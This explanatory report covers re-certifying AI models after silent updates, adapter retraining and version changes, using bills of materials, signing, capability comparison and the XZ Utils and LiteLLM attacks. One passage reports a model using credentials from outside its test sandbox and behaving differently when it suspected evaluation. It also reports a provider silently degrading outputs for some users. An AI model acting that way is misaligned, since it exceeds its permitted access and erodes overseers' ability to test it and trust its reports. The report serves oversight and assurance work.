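# Re-certifying AI models after silent updates, fine-tuning and version changes

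## What an approval covers and what can change after it

An approval is a decision, based on an examination, that an organisation may use a component for a stated purpose. A component is any part that people can identify separately, such as a code library, a model or an online service. When a formal body issues the approval, people call it certification. The examination covers the product as it was at the time, but the developer continues to work on it. Within months the organisation may be running a retrained model, a newer version, or a model that its provider has altered without changing its name, all under the earlier approval. Re-certification of an AI model is a new examination to decide whether that approval still holds after a change.

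Makers of security products have long faced the same problem. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which governments recognise each other's security evaluations of IT products, a certificate covers only the versions and configurations it specifies. *What happens when a certified product changes?*, from the CC Users Forum, explains that a certificate for v1.0 does not apply to v1.0.1. To avoid a full re-evaluation after every patch, Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2004) set out two routes. The developer analyses the change and reports to the authority that oversaw the original evaluation. If the authority finds the impact minor, it adds the new version to a list attached to the old certificate. If it finds the impact major, an independent evaluator examines the changed product, reusing earlier results for the unchanged parts, and the authority issues a new certificate.

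The drafters admitted that they had no fixed method for telling major changes from minor ones. They warned against judging by size, because a change to most of a product may leave its security assurance intact, while a change to one small part may have far-reaching effects. The same version in a new operating environment also counts as a changed product. Only a full re-evaluation, not the lighter route, gives assurance against attack methods discovered after the original certificate.

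Proposals for approving AI systems set similar limits on what an approval covers. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for authorising AI systems, Srivastava (2026) argues that a decision to deploy applies to a "configured system", meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and operating context, and that test results count as evidence only about the set-up that the testers examined, under the same conditions and for a limited time. Srivastava acknowledges that the method has not yet been validated in practice. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Defense Department, likewise makes assurance depend on the system staying within its defined scope, and calls for reassessment at regular intervals and after every major change.

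*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation rules for software tools presume that a change ends an approval unless the applicant shows otherwise. It finds the opposite default in AI governance documents, which stay valid indefinitely because they do not state when they lapse. This claim is too broad if it includes legislation, since the EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". It is more plausible for the approval memos that ordinary organisations keep on file.

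### Weights, adapters and model names

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and together with the architecture they determine how the model computes its outputs. Some developers publish the weights. A customer can keep a copy of such an "open-weight" model and compute a hash of the file, a short value that in practice changes whenever the file changes. By comparing hashes, the customer can check whether today's weights are the ones the examiners tested.

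Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data or rewards, can change a model's capabilities as well as its tone. The second International AI Safety Report attributes a growing share of capability improvements to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including refinement for specific tasks (quoted in the law-blog post *AI Safety*, 2026).

Many organisations fine-tune with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model without rewriting it. The common LoRA method leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, where B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the two thin matrices hold 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4 per cent as many. The adapter is usually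 stored in its own file, so retraining it can change what the whole model produces without changing the hash of the base model.

A customer using a hosted model has no file to hash. The provider runs the model, and the customer sends requests to an endpoint, which consists of a network address and a model name. The customer therefore relies on the name to identify the model. The provider promises that a pinned version will always refer to the same snapshot of the model, but it may point an alias at a newer one. The two can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. For older models, Anthropic offered aliases ending in "-latest", which it typically moved within a week of a new release, and it advised customers to use specific versions in production.

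A model's behaviour can change even when its name is pinned. Anthropic commits to not changing the weights behind an existing name, but it can change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model, and it warns that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A silent update is a change that a provider makes to a hosted model or its serving set-up without telling customers.

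### Capability, usual behaviour and safeguards

A change can alter a component's capabilities, its usual behaviour or its safeguards. Capabilities are what the component can do when used competently, and usual behaviour is what it does in ordinary use. Safeguards are the filters, refusals and access rules that restrict users' access to those capabilities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, separates capabilities, such as offensive hacking skill, from propensities, such as a tendency to invent facts. It also lists "affordances", including access to tools, as a source of risk.

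A model's capability, behaviour and safeguards can change in different directions within a single release. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names: Fable 5.2, which is broadly available and has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5.2, which organisations have to apply for. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures. On capability, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 per cent for another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off. Anthropic also tested the model's behaviour in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed test environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with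 21 per cent for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust.

A reviewer who looked only at the sandbox figure would conclude that the model had become better behaved and would miss its improvement at finding bugs. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1. The sandbox figure is also less reliable, because the new models' outputs expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behavior in real use harder to predict.

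Safeguards also make capability harder to measure. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a customer who tests Fable's hacking skill through the normal interface may be testing Opus 4.8. Approving Fable also means approving weights that can do whatever Mythos can, behind a stricter filter. If the provider relaxed that filter, users could use more of that capability without any further training of the model.

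### A public agency and its document assistant

Imagine a public agency that approves an AI assistant to read letters from the public, summarise them and draft replies. The vendor's product has three main components. An open-source library extracts the text from scanned letters. An open-weight model on the agency's servers writes the summaries, with an adapter that a contractor trained on the agency's past work. A hosted model, which the software calls by name over the network, drafts the replies. The examiners tried the assistant on sample letters, checked that it refused certain requests, and noted that it could only read incoming files and save drafts. The agency signed the approval in January.

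Five things happen in the following year.

1. The library's maintainers publish an update, and the agency installs it.
2. The contractor retrains the adapter on newer letters.
3. The provider changes the hosted model, and the name in the agency's software stays the same.
4. The vendor switches on a new AI feature in the product. The agency installs nothing.
5. Staff connect the assistant to the case database and to outgoing mail. All the weights stay as they were.

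### The argument for review on change

The agency cannot repeat the January examination every week, but it can try to repeat the relevant parts whenever something changes. To do so, it needs triggers, which are rules for which events start a new review. The argument that these partial reviews keep the approval valid has four premises.

1. Identity: the approval refers to a definite object, so that people can tell whether the thing now running is the thing that the examiners tested.
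2. Visibility: every relevant change to the object leaves a record that the approver can see.
3. Trigger: the record starts a review.
4. Measurement: the review can tell whether capability rose.

If all four premises hold, no change can raise the assistant's capability without the agency finding out. But each step depends on the ones before it, so even small failure rates compound. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier steps did, the agency catches only about two gains in three (0.9 to the fourth power is 0.66). The argument also covers only gains that come from a change. If users discover a better way to prompt an unchanged model, there is no record of a change and nothing triggers a review. The lighter Common Criteria route similarly leaves out newly discovered attacks. A fixed expiry date, which Srivastava recommends alongside triggers, at least makes the approver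 review the model again.

When staff connect the new tools, every hash still matches, but the assistant can now send mail. On Srivastava's definition, the agency has a different system from the one it approved. In the European Commission's chapter, however, versions with access to different tools can still be versions of the same model. An approval that named only the model therefore leaves room for dispute about whether it still applies. Under the UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, developers and operators are to assess the risk of any permissions that an AI system receives on other systems, and to grant only those it needs. That helps if staff realise that connecting a tool grants the assistant such permissions.

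Retraining an adapter also raises the question of whether the system is still the same one. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a hospital triage program that its provider retrains overnight for about a month, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same. Many clinicians think it is a different system and want a full reassessment. Ferrario argues that a system remains the same if it keeps its intended function, the requirements for performing that function properly, and the degree to which it meets them. By that standard, the triage program has probably become a new system, unless the provider had specified the changes in advance. The standard is a philosophical proposal, and it does not cover new capabilities outside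 the intended function. A model that gained an unrelated skill in retraining would count as the same system if it still did its intended job as well as before.

Sometimes the tested model and the released model differ from the start. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that this version was stronger at AI research and development than the one Anthropic released. That difference made the test more cautious, but in another case the tested version could be the weaker one.

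Changes are hardest to see in the hosted model. If the agency's software used an alias, the approval never identified a fixed version. If it used a pinned version, the provider may still have changed a classifier or a router. For example, iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that in Fable 5, the June 2026 predecessor of Fable 5.2, the provider's system limited the model's usefulness without notifying the user when it detected someone trying to build a competing frontier AI. A document assistant would be very unlikely to trigger this, but the case shows that a provider can build in a change in performance that leaves the customer no record.

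It is unclear whether the vendor's new feature triggers re-certification, and staff may not notice the change. The vendor may well announce it in release notes or an email to the account manager, but somebody must then recognise the announcement as a change to an approved product. Office staff usually take "change" to mean that the IT department installed something. The library update, by contrast, can look too routine to prompt a review. Under the illustrative defaults Srivastava proposes, a small patch to a component has no effect on evidence that depends on that component but not critically. Srivastava notes that the scheme does not model the accumulation of many such patches and tells adopters to set their own limit.

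Measurement matters in all five events, most plainly for the library and the adapter, where the agency can hold both the old and new files. Comparing the files will show that something changed, but *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) observes that testing whether two models differ at all is of little use here, because every useful update makes a difference. The paper proposes a more precise guarantee that, outside the area the developer meant to change, the new model makes a different decision from the old one on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that this guarantee is wrong is at most α. For the retrained adapter, the agency could learn that summaries of ordinary letters had hardly changed. It would not learn whether the changes were good or bad, because the guarantee counts improvements and failures alike. Nor would ordinary letters show what the model could do with requests that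 nobody at the agency normally makes. That requires elicitation, a deliberate effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools or further training.

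## What a software bill of materials records about an AI model

Before the agency can review a change, it needs a record of what it approved and a way to notice when the system no longer matches it. For ordinary software, that record is usually a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the software's components with their versions and identifiers. Security teams use SBOMs mainly to deal with newly discovered flaws. When researchers report a flaw in a code library, an organisation can search its SBOMs for the library instead of asking every vendor. An approver can also compare this month's SBOM with January's to see which components have changed. An SBOM for AI, or AIBOM, adds information on models, datasets and AI-specific security measures.

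### Fields that could reveal a change

The current baseline for SBOMs is the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in July 2026 with 17 international partner agencies. It replaces a US list from 2021 and covers all software, including AI systems and software that a provider hosts.

A component's version is the label its producer uses to mark a change, and its identifiers are the keys under which databases list it. Both usually depend on the producer to keep them up to date. If the contractor retrains the adapter but still calls it 1.0, both entries can stay the same. If a producer gives no version, the SBOM's author enters "unknown".

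The hash is harder to get wrong, because anyone who has the file can compute it. The 2021 list did not include a hash. Authors who cannot access the file enter "unknown" for the hash too.

The timestamp is easy to misread because it gives the date somebody last edited the SBOM. It changes when a clerk corrects the name of a licence, but retraining the model doesn't change it until somebody updates the SBOM. A dependency entry records that one component needs another to operate. If the vendor replaced the open-weight model beneath the adapter, the entry linking the two would change.

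Under CISA's rule on frequency, the software's producer or the SBOM's author should generate a new SBOM for every new build or release, even one that only updates a dependency. If someone merely finds a mistake in the old SBOM, the author issues a revised one. The agency could therefore treat each new SBOM as notice of a possible change, compare it with the approved one and pass the differences to a reviewer. This works well for the text-extraction library, because the update changes the version number and hash, so that line shows up in the comparison. Finding out whether the new code can do more than the old requires analysis of the code itself.

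CISA's coverage rule works less well for models. It lets an SBOM leave out files that contain no code, although the SBOM may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. A file of weights typically contains only numbers, so a vendor could read the rule as permission to leave the adapter off the list. However, CISA counts AI systems among possible components, which supports listing the adapter. CISA also acknowledges that AI software may have components that the minimum elements miss, but it added no elements for them and refers readers to a separate list that the G7 countries had published two months earlier.

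### What the G7 list adds

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies and the European Commission, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* in May 2026. Its 50 elements cover the SBOM itself, the whole system, its models and datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. They supplement the general SBOM elements, so CISA's rule on new versions should apply to them too.

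For each model, the list includes a version, identifiers and a hash, with the same instruction to enter "unknown" when the author cannot access the file. It also includes a model timestamp, the date of the latest update to the model itself. This fills the gap left by CISA's timestamp when someone knows that date. The dependency entry is also broader and can record that one component is "largely derived from" another, which suits a fine-tuned model and its predecessor.

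An entry on training properties covers the techniques the developer used, including stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of outputs guide the training. If the contractor switched from imitating old summaries to reinforcement learning, this entry should change, and a reviewer would have good reason to look closer. If the contractor ran the same procedure on newer letters, the entry would stay the same, although the letters could still appear in the dataset section, which has its own hash, if the contractor lists them. The working group's examples for training properties also include a link to documentation, and that link would not change if someone rewrote the page.

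The model description is a free-text element covering capability, known limitations and lineage (the models from which this one descends). Under the guidance, it need not include any test, score or date. Software that compares two descriptions can detect only changes in wording, so it will report no difference if the producer copies last year's paragraph. The performance indicators do not provide a measure of capability either, since the examples are properties such as resistance to manipulation, uptime and response time, so there is no separate element for recording a large gain in hacking skill.

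The working group considered adding an element for a system's level of decision-making or autonomy, which it acknowledged could help in assessing the damage from a compromise. It left the element out, noting that different jurisdictions may address autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. This omission matters to the agency when staff connect the assistant to outgoing mail. The agency could record the new connection under the G7 element for data flows, which can list the programming interfaces of external services, but it would have to keep its own SBOM to do so. The vendor shipped nothing when staff made the connection, so it had no reason to issue a new SBOM.

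### Before and after for the adapter and the hosted model

Suppose the agency does keep an SBOM for AI covering the whole assistant. The table compares its January entries with those recorded after the contractor retrained the adapter and the provider silently updated the hosted model. The entries are invented but follow the G7 definitions.

| Element | Adapter in January | Adapter after retraining | Hosted model in January | Hosted model after the silent update |
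|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.0 | 1.1 | the provider's model name | the same name |
| Hash | 9c41… | e07b… | unknown | unknown |
| Model timestamp | 8 January | 3 June | the published release date | the same date |
| Lineage | the open-weight base model | the same base model | unknown | unknown |
| Training properties | LoRA fine-tuning on past summaries | LoRA fine-tuning on past summaries | link to the provider's documentation | the same link |
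| Description | summarises letters from the public | summarises letters from the public | drafts and edits text | drafts and edits text |

The comparison is enough to trigger a review of the adapter, because a new hash would prove that the file had changed even if the contractor forgot to raise the version number. But the hash doesn't show how much the adapter's behaviour has changed, or in which direction, so it can't help the reviewer decide how deep the review should go. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) altered a single byte in one file of a model, and their loading check rejected the file because its hash no longer matched. An adapter would also have a new hash if it had been trained on a thousand new letters, trained on working attacks against software, or merely saved again with a different label inside the file.

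For the hosted model, both columns are identical, even though the SBOM's author has done everything correctly. CISA tells SBOM authors to distinguish what they do not know from what they are withholding, so that readers can see where the gaps are. But comparing "unknown" with "unknown" reveals no difference to investigate. The frequency rule does not help, because the assistant's vendor has issued no new build. A sensible approver would take an unknown hash as a sign that the inventory cannot monitor this component, and would give the component's approval a fixed expiry date.

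The provider could fill in some of these blanks, since it holds the file. A published hash of the weights would not change if the provider altered only the routers or classifiers around them. The G7 element for security controls includes input and output filters, so a provider that kept a full SBOM for AI could record a change to a classifier there. The agency would have to trust that the published record described the model answering its requests, because proving which model a provider is serving requires other methods.

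Hosted software changes often, and CISA acknowledges that issuing an SBOM for every change could overwhelm both its producer and its operator. CISA says the right frequency may need further specification, and points to programming interfaces that capture snapshots of rapidly changing code as a partial answer. The agency's software could use such an interface to fetch the provider's current SBOM every morning and compare it with the previous day's.

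Neither list obliges a provider to offer this. The G7 elements are voluntary, and CISA's list creates no new requirements. Some laws do require SBOMs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include one in their technical documentation. An approver who wants daily snapshots of a hosted model will probably have to negotiate them in the contract.

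### How the two main formats represent models

Most organisations exchange SBOMs in one of two formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. In CycloneDX, a model is a type of component. The sample record in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes a text-to-speech model. Under "pedigree", it lists the base model that the developer started from, with that model's version number and a link to its record. The sample record also contains a model card, a structured summary of the model's task, architecture, training data, inputs and outputs, with a section for quantitative analysis. According to the documentation of SBoM, a software library that implements the format, every model component in CycloneDX 1.7 should have a model card.

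A hosted model fits more naturally under CycloneDX's services, which are external interfaces that software may call. A service's entry can include its address, authentication requirements and the kinds of data that flow in each direction. This would help the agency see that letters from the public leave its servers. A silent update would not change the entry, because the address and data flows stay the same.

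Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory checked both formats for counterparts to 26 security-related fields for AI models. They found nine in SPDX 3.0 and seven in CycloneDX 1.6. SPDX covered evaluation better, with fields for benchmark results and the datasets behind them, and it could also name the base model. Neither format had a field for adapters or for quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. The comparison may understate CycloneDX's coverage, because it lists no counterpart for the base model, although CycloneDX's own sample includes one under "pedigree".

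Even without a dedicated field, the agency can list its adapter as a separate component with its own hash, as in the table above. Problems arise when several vendors do this in different ways, or when one vendor lists the base model and adapter as one item and gives only the base model's hash. In the second case, the contractor could retrain the adapter without changing the SBOM.

### What a signature proves

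An SBOM's reader also needs to know whether the hash in it is genuine, because someone who replaced a model file could also replace the hash in an unsigned list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that the Open Source Security Foundation and industry partners developed to prevent this. The producer computes a hash for every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The producer then puts the hashes in a single list and signs it with a private cryptographic key. The customer checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes from the files on disk, and compares them with the list. If any hash differs, the check fails. Companies already use the method. IBM, for instance, gives users of its Granite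 models the commands to check its signature.

A successful check proves that the files came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has altered them since they were signed. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends repeating the check immediately before the software loads the model, to catch later tampering. The coalition also says that anyone who fine-tunes a model must sign the new version. In the agency's case, the contractor would sign each retrained adapter, and the agency would refuse any adapter without the contractor's signature. This would keep out adapters from strangers, but any adapter the contractor retrained and signed would pass the check.

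Signatures can cover more than file hashes. Under the coalition's scheme, a producer can also sign claims about how it made the model or what properties the model has, such as a particular score on a benchmark. Other organisations can add signed claims, including claims about capabilities. A signed test result comes closer to a record of capability than the free-text description does, because it is tied to one exact set of files. When the contractor retrains the adapter, the old score applies only to the old hash, and the new adapter has no score until somebody tests it. The agency could set its software to load only adapters with a signed test result for their current hash, so that each retrained adapter would need a new test before the software loaded it.

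Such a policy depends on the quality of the test. The signature shows who reported the score and makes any later change to it detectable, but it doesn't show whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the adapter can do. The coalition acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells producers to combine it with rigorous testing. It also relies on customers to stop trusting signers who make false claims, which helps only after someone discovers that a claim is false.

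Signing does little for the hosted model, because the agency has no files to check. Existing signatures protect stored model files but not the outputs of a running model, as Sharif points out in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft proposes signing each output together with the version of the model that produced it. The draft is not a standard, and the agency could not use the scheme until providers adopted it.

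### The case for inventories and its limits

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) make the policy case for AIBOMs. An organisation that knows its components can respond quickly when somebody discovers a compromised dataset or model. Buyers who can see where components come from can also reward vendors who choose them carefully. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that governments and large customers could begin before anyone agrees on a format, by requiring vendors to know what is in their products and answer questions about it. A European company could then ask a vendor whether its training data met certain privacy requirements without demanding the full list of sources.

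They argue that the G7's minimum list can hardly serve as a baseline when it describes itself as "not mandatory", and that elements such as "security controls" are so open-ended that organisations will fill them in differently. They also say that the list is not based on wider community input. For models, they propose a shorter set focused on names, versions, hashes, licences, suppliers and lineage, with links to further documentation. This set would be easier to fill in consistently, but it omits the description of capabilities. They consider some entries, including the one that would identify something as an adapter, too immature to require broadly.

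Friedman and Leiserson also note that many of the largest commercial developers treat their models' training data and lineage as trade secrets, so this information will often be missing for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields anyway and have vendors mark them as unknown, hoping that visible gaps and pressure from customers will gradually make disclosure normal. That may work for lineage, but it would not reveal a silent update in the meantime, and they accept that an AIBOM cannot fully capture how a system behaves at a given moment.

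The Johns Hopkins researchers came to distrust inventories after designing an AIBOM in a pilot project named Smurf. The AIBOM had ten categories of information, from training data to usage limits. After completing it, they still did not understand the model's security. Many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could check, and filling in entries by hand took too much work to continue at scale. In a further pilot, they applied the AIBOM to the laboratory's internal AI platform and to Meta's Llama 3.3 models. They concluded that a list of components does not show how those components interact to create exploitable weaknesses.

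They then built the AI Risk Scanning framework (AIRS), which replaces most of the descriptions with automated checks on the model, and tried it on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The file checks worked. The loader caught the altered byte and blocked a file in a format that can run hidden code. The behaviour checks were much weaker. One looks for contamination, meaning that particular texts were in the model's training data, by measuring the probability the model assigns to them. In a trial with only 30 items, it scored 0.646 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.512 for a control. With 5 per cent false alarms allowed, it caught half of the contaminated items. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such probes to identify models that need a closer look, and advise against using them to decide whether to accept a model.

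The trial shows that the automated evidence still falls short of a capability test, though it covered only one model and does not show that behavioural checks must fail. Of the 41 fields in AIRS, the closest to a record of capability are those for benchmark results, which are recommended but not required. An optional field records drift in a model's answers to a set of standard prompts, which would be useful to the agency after a retraining. AIRS does not cover tools, connectors or agents, so staff could connect the assistant to outgoing mail without affecting any of the framework's checks.

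*TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, tries to make the inventory itself more trustworthy. It argues that CycloneDX and SPDX can list a model's parts without cryptographically linking the trained weights to the data and code that produced them. It proposes a signed and versioned record for each dataset, training program, configuration file and set of weights, with links between the records. If somebody later discovers that a dataset is poisoned, meaning that an attacker has planted harmful examples in it, an organisation can follow the links to every model trained on it. The proposal also aims for records that can grow as a model changes, so that the whole inventory doesn't have to be regenerated often. That aim is hard to reconcile with CISA's rule that every update needs a new SBOM.

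With these records, the agency would learn considerably more than it could from a changed hash: which letters the contractor had used to retrain the adapter, which program had run, and whether anyone had altered the result. Safronov and colleagues caution that "trusted" in their scheme does not mean "secure", since the scheme depends on honest data suppliers and signers. They also have not yet worked out how to withdraw trust from a component that turns out to be compromised. Even with honest signers, the links show only where the adapter came from. A contractor could correctly sign all the data and code behind an adapter that had also become good at writing attack software, and every integrity check would pass.

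## How security review finds new capabilities in updated software

A changed hash shows that a component is different. For ordinary code, reviewers can also check whether the new version can do things the old one could not. Security researchers use "capability" here to mean access: whether the code can read or write files, open network connections, obtain credentials such as passwords and access keys, or start other programs. For a model, the word also covers skill. Access is easier to check than skill because a program can get it only through a limited set of named operations.

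Most security scanning looks for flaws already reported. Google's *Capslock* (2023), which announced a free tool for Go programs, argues for also checking what software can access. A data analysis package has no obvious need for the network, and a logging library shouldn't need to run code from elsewhere. If an update adds either ability, a reviewer has reason to look more closely, even if nobody has reported a flaw.

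### How the comparison works

A program relies on the operating system to open a file or network connection, and a Go program usually does this through the language's standard library. Capslock starts from a list that matches parts of that library to capabilities. In Google's definitions, everything in the "os" package counts as operating-system access by default, but the function that changes a file's owner counts as file access. Credentials have no category of their own. Programs often keep access keys in environment variables, and reading those variables counts as reading system state.

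The analysis then has four steps.

1. Capslock reads the source code of a package and of everything it depends on, and builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others.
2. It follows the calls from each function. If any path ends at a function on the list, the package has that capability, however many other libraries the path runs through.
3. It writes a report that gives an example path for each capability.
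4. When a new version appears, the reviewer runs Capslock again with the "compare" option described in Google's *Using Capslock*, which lists the capabilities that differ from the saved report.

git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026), a tool built on Capslock, automates the last step. It stores the accepted list of capabilities next to the program's code and stops the build when a new one appears. In the example in its documentation, a web application gains the ability to run other programs because it calls an image-resizing library that starts one. The output names every function along the path, and the developer either accepts the new list or removes the call. All four premises of the argument for review on change hold here, at least for access. *NodeShield* (2025) goes a step further and adds a list of seven capabilities per package to the SBOM for JavaScript programs, so that an approver could find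 new access by comparing two inventories.

Comparing versions by broad capability category can miss changes within a category. deps.dev's *google.golang.org/grpc* gives Capslock's results for gRPC, a library that programs use to call each other over a network. A version from July 2022 and one from July 2023 have the same twelve capabilities, but indirect uses of the ability to run other programs rose from none to 871. The cause could be a new dependency or a change in the analysis, and someone would have to read the call paths to find out.

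Capslock also raises false alarms. As Google's *Caveats* explains, it assumes that every block of code might run, so it reports file access even if the code that accesses files never runs. It cannot follow calls into code written in C or assembly, and reports only that the program makes such calls. Many text-recognition libraries are written in C or C++, and if the agency's is too, the agency would need a different tool.

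### How well it works

Ohm, Pohl and Boes (2023), in *You Can Run But You Can't Hide*, measured how often harmless updates add capabilities, meaning built-in modules and global objects that the code uses. They studied the 1,000 most depended-upon JavaScript packages on the npm registry and assumed that all of them were harmless. Of the patch updates, which should only fix bugs, 85.3 per cent added no capabilities, compared with 59.8 per cent of minor updates and 37.5 per cent of major ones.

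They also replayed ten real attacks in which someone had added malicious code to an update of a trusted package. For each attack, they recorded the capabilities of the last clean version, then ran the malicious version with any new access blocked. This stopped nine of the attacks, though in five of them it also crashed the program. They could not get the tenth attack to run. The method worked so well because none of the clean versions had used the access that the attack needed.

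False alarms matter more at scale. Suppose one patch update in 10,000 is malicious. On these figures, about 1,470 harmless updates would also need new access, so a reviewer would have to find the one bad update among nearly 1,500 alerts. An agency that watches forty libraries might see a few alerts a month, which it can manage, but its reviewers will be used to alerts turning out to be harmless.

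Attackers can also choose a package that already has the access they want. Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025) tested this in *GoLeash* by planting malicious code in the packages of five Go programs, including Kubernetes. They compared Capslock with their own tool, GoLeash, which monitors a running program and traces each operating system request to the package responsible. When the planted code stole data, Capslock flagged 176 of the 288 packages that both tools could analyse (about 61 per cent), and GoLeash flagged 284. Cesarano and colleagues attribute the gap to Capslock's broader categories. Capslock has one category for reading and writing files, for instance, so planted code that reads files adds no new capability to the list for a package that already writes them.

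These researchers were testing their own tool, GoLeash. It also has a blind spot, because it only monitors code that runs during the test. Capslock could analyse another 1,056 packages that the test never used, and it flagged the planted code in 725 of them, so a careful reviewer would want both kinds of tool.

### Fresh consent for extensions and apps

Browser and phone makers show a similar comparison to ordinary users. When an update to a Chrome extension asks for permissions that carry a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. Android and iOS prompt users later, when an app first tries to use the camera, contacts or location, whether the code that does this was in the original app or arrived in an update.

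Users are asked to approve a new behavior only if the permission list distinguishes it from what they have already allowed. An extension that can already read every web page can start sending those pages to an advertiser without asking again. Android grants network access at installation without a prompt, so an update that adds it doesn't prompt the user either. Users also tend to click through the prompts they do see. Ohm and colleagues cite research finding that users pay little attention to some permission requests and don't fully understand the ones they read. For this reason, their own tool sets its policy without asking the user.

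Another problem in an organisation is that the consent prompt usually goes to the person who wants the feature. When the agency's staff connect the assistant to outgoing mail, a consent screen may well appear, and one of them will accept it. The prompt could trigger re-certification only if it went to whoever signed the approval.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in early 2024, contained a backdoor. The contributor who added it had spent about two years earning the original maintainer's trust. On some Linux systems, the remote login program loads the XZ compression library, so the backdoor would have let an attacker with the right secret key run commands on the machine.

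Each release changed the inventory with a new version number and a new hash, and the contributor had signed it as a legitimate maintainer. An approver comparing SBOMs would have seen a routine upgrade from the usual source.

A comparison of the source code would very likely have missed the backdoor. The library is written in C, and the attacker had disguised the harmful part as test data, which the build process added to the finished library. Inspecting the finished library might have shown that compression code was interfering with logins, if anyone had checked for this. Run-time monitoring would have detected little until the attacker used the key.

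Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in XZ Utils while testing an unrelated database. He investigated because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should and using too much processor time. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, before most widely used Linux versions had adopted the affected releases.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface, so it often holds the keys to all of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the added code appears to have collected credentials and sent them to a server unrelated to the project.

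*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system downloaded without pinning it to a specific version. Dholakia and Jaff believe that a compromised version ran with access to the project's publishing credentials, which attackers then used to upload the releases. Trivy was not part of LiteLLM itself, so even a complete SBOM would not have listed it.

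Both releases had new version numbers and hashes, so an inventory made after installation would have recorded the change but not shown that anything was wrong. A capability comparison would have been of limited help because LiteLLM normally reads access keys and sends data over the network. Version 1.82.8 also started another program whenever Python started. A comparison might have caught that if it covered the added file and if earlier versions never started programs. Capslock has no version for Python.

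A mistake by the attackers exposed the attack. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recounts that the malicious file kept triggering itself until it crashed an engineer's machine. The engineer had not chosen to install LiteLLM; a code editor plugin had pulled it in. FutureSearch also noticed that the project's public code repository had no release matching 1.82.8. That check requires no analysis of capabilities, and the maintainers later did a similar one, comparing older releases with the repository to show that those releases were clean.

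Pinning dependency versions did more good than any analysis. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image fixes the version of each dependency. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026) counted 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 88 per cent of them had version rules that would have allowed the malicious releases. LiteLLM's maintainers say the releases were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI puts the exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes. Either is far too short for a review to finish after installation. The maintainers now plan a waiting period before their own build system adopts new versions of other packages. The agency could do the same with its text-extraction library, though it would then get security fixes a few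 days late.

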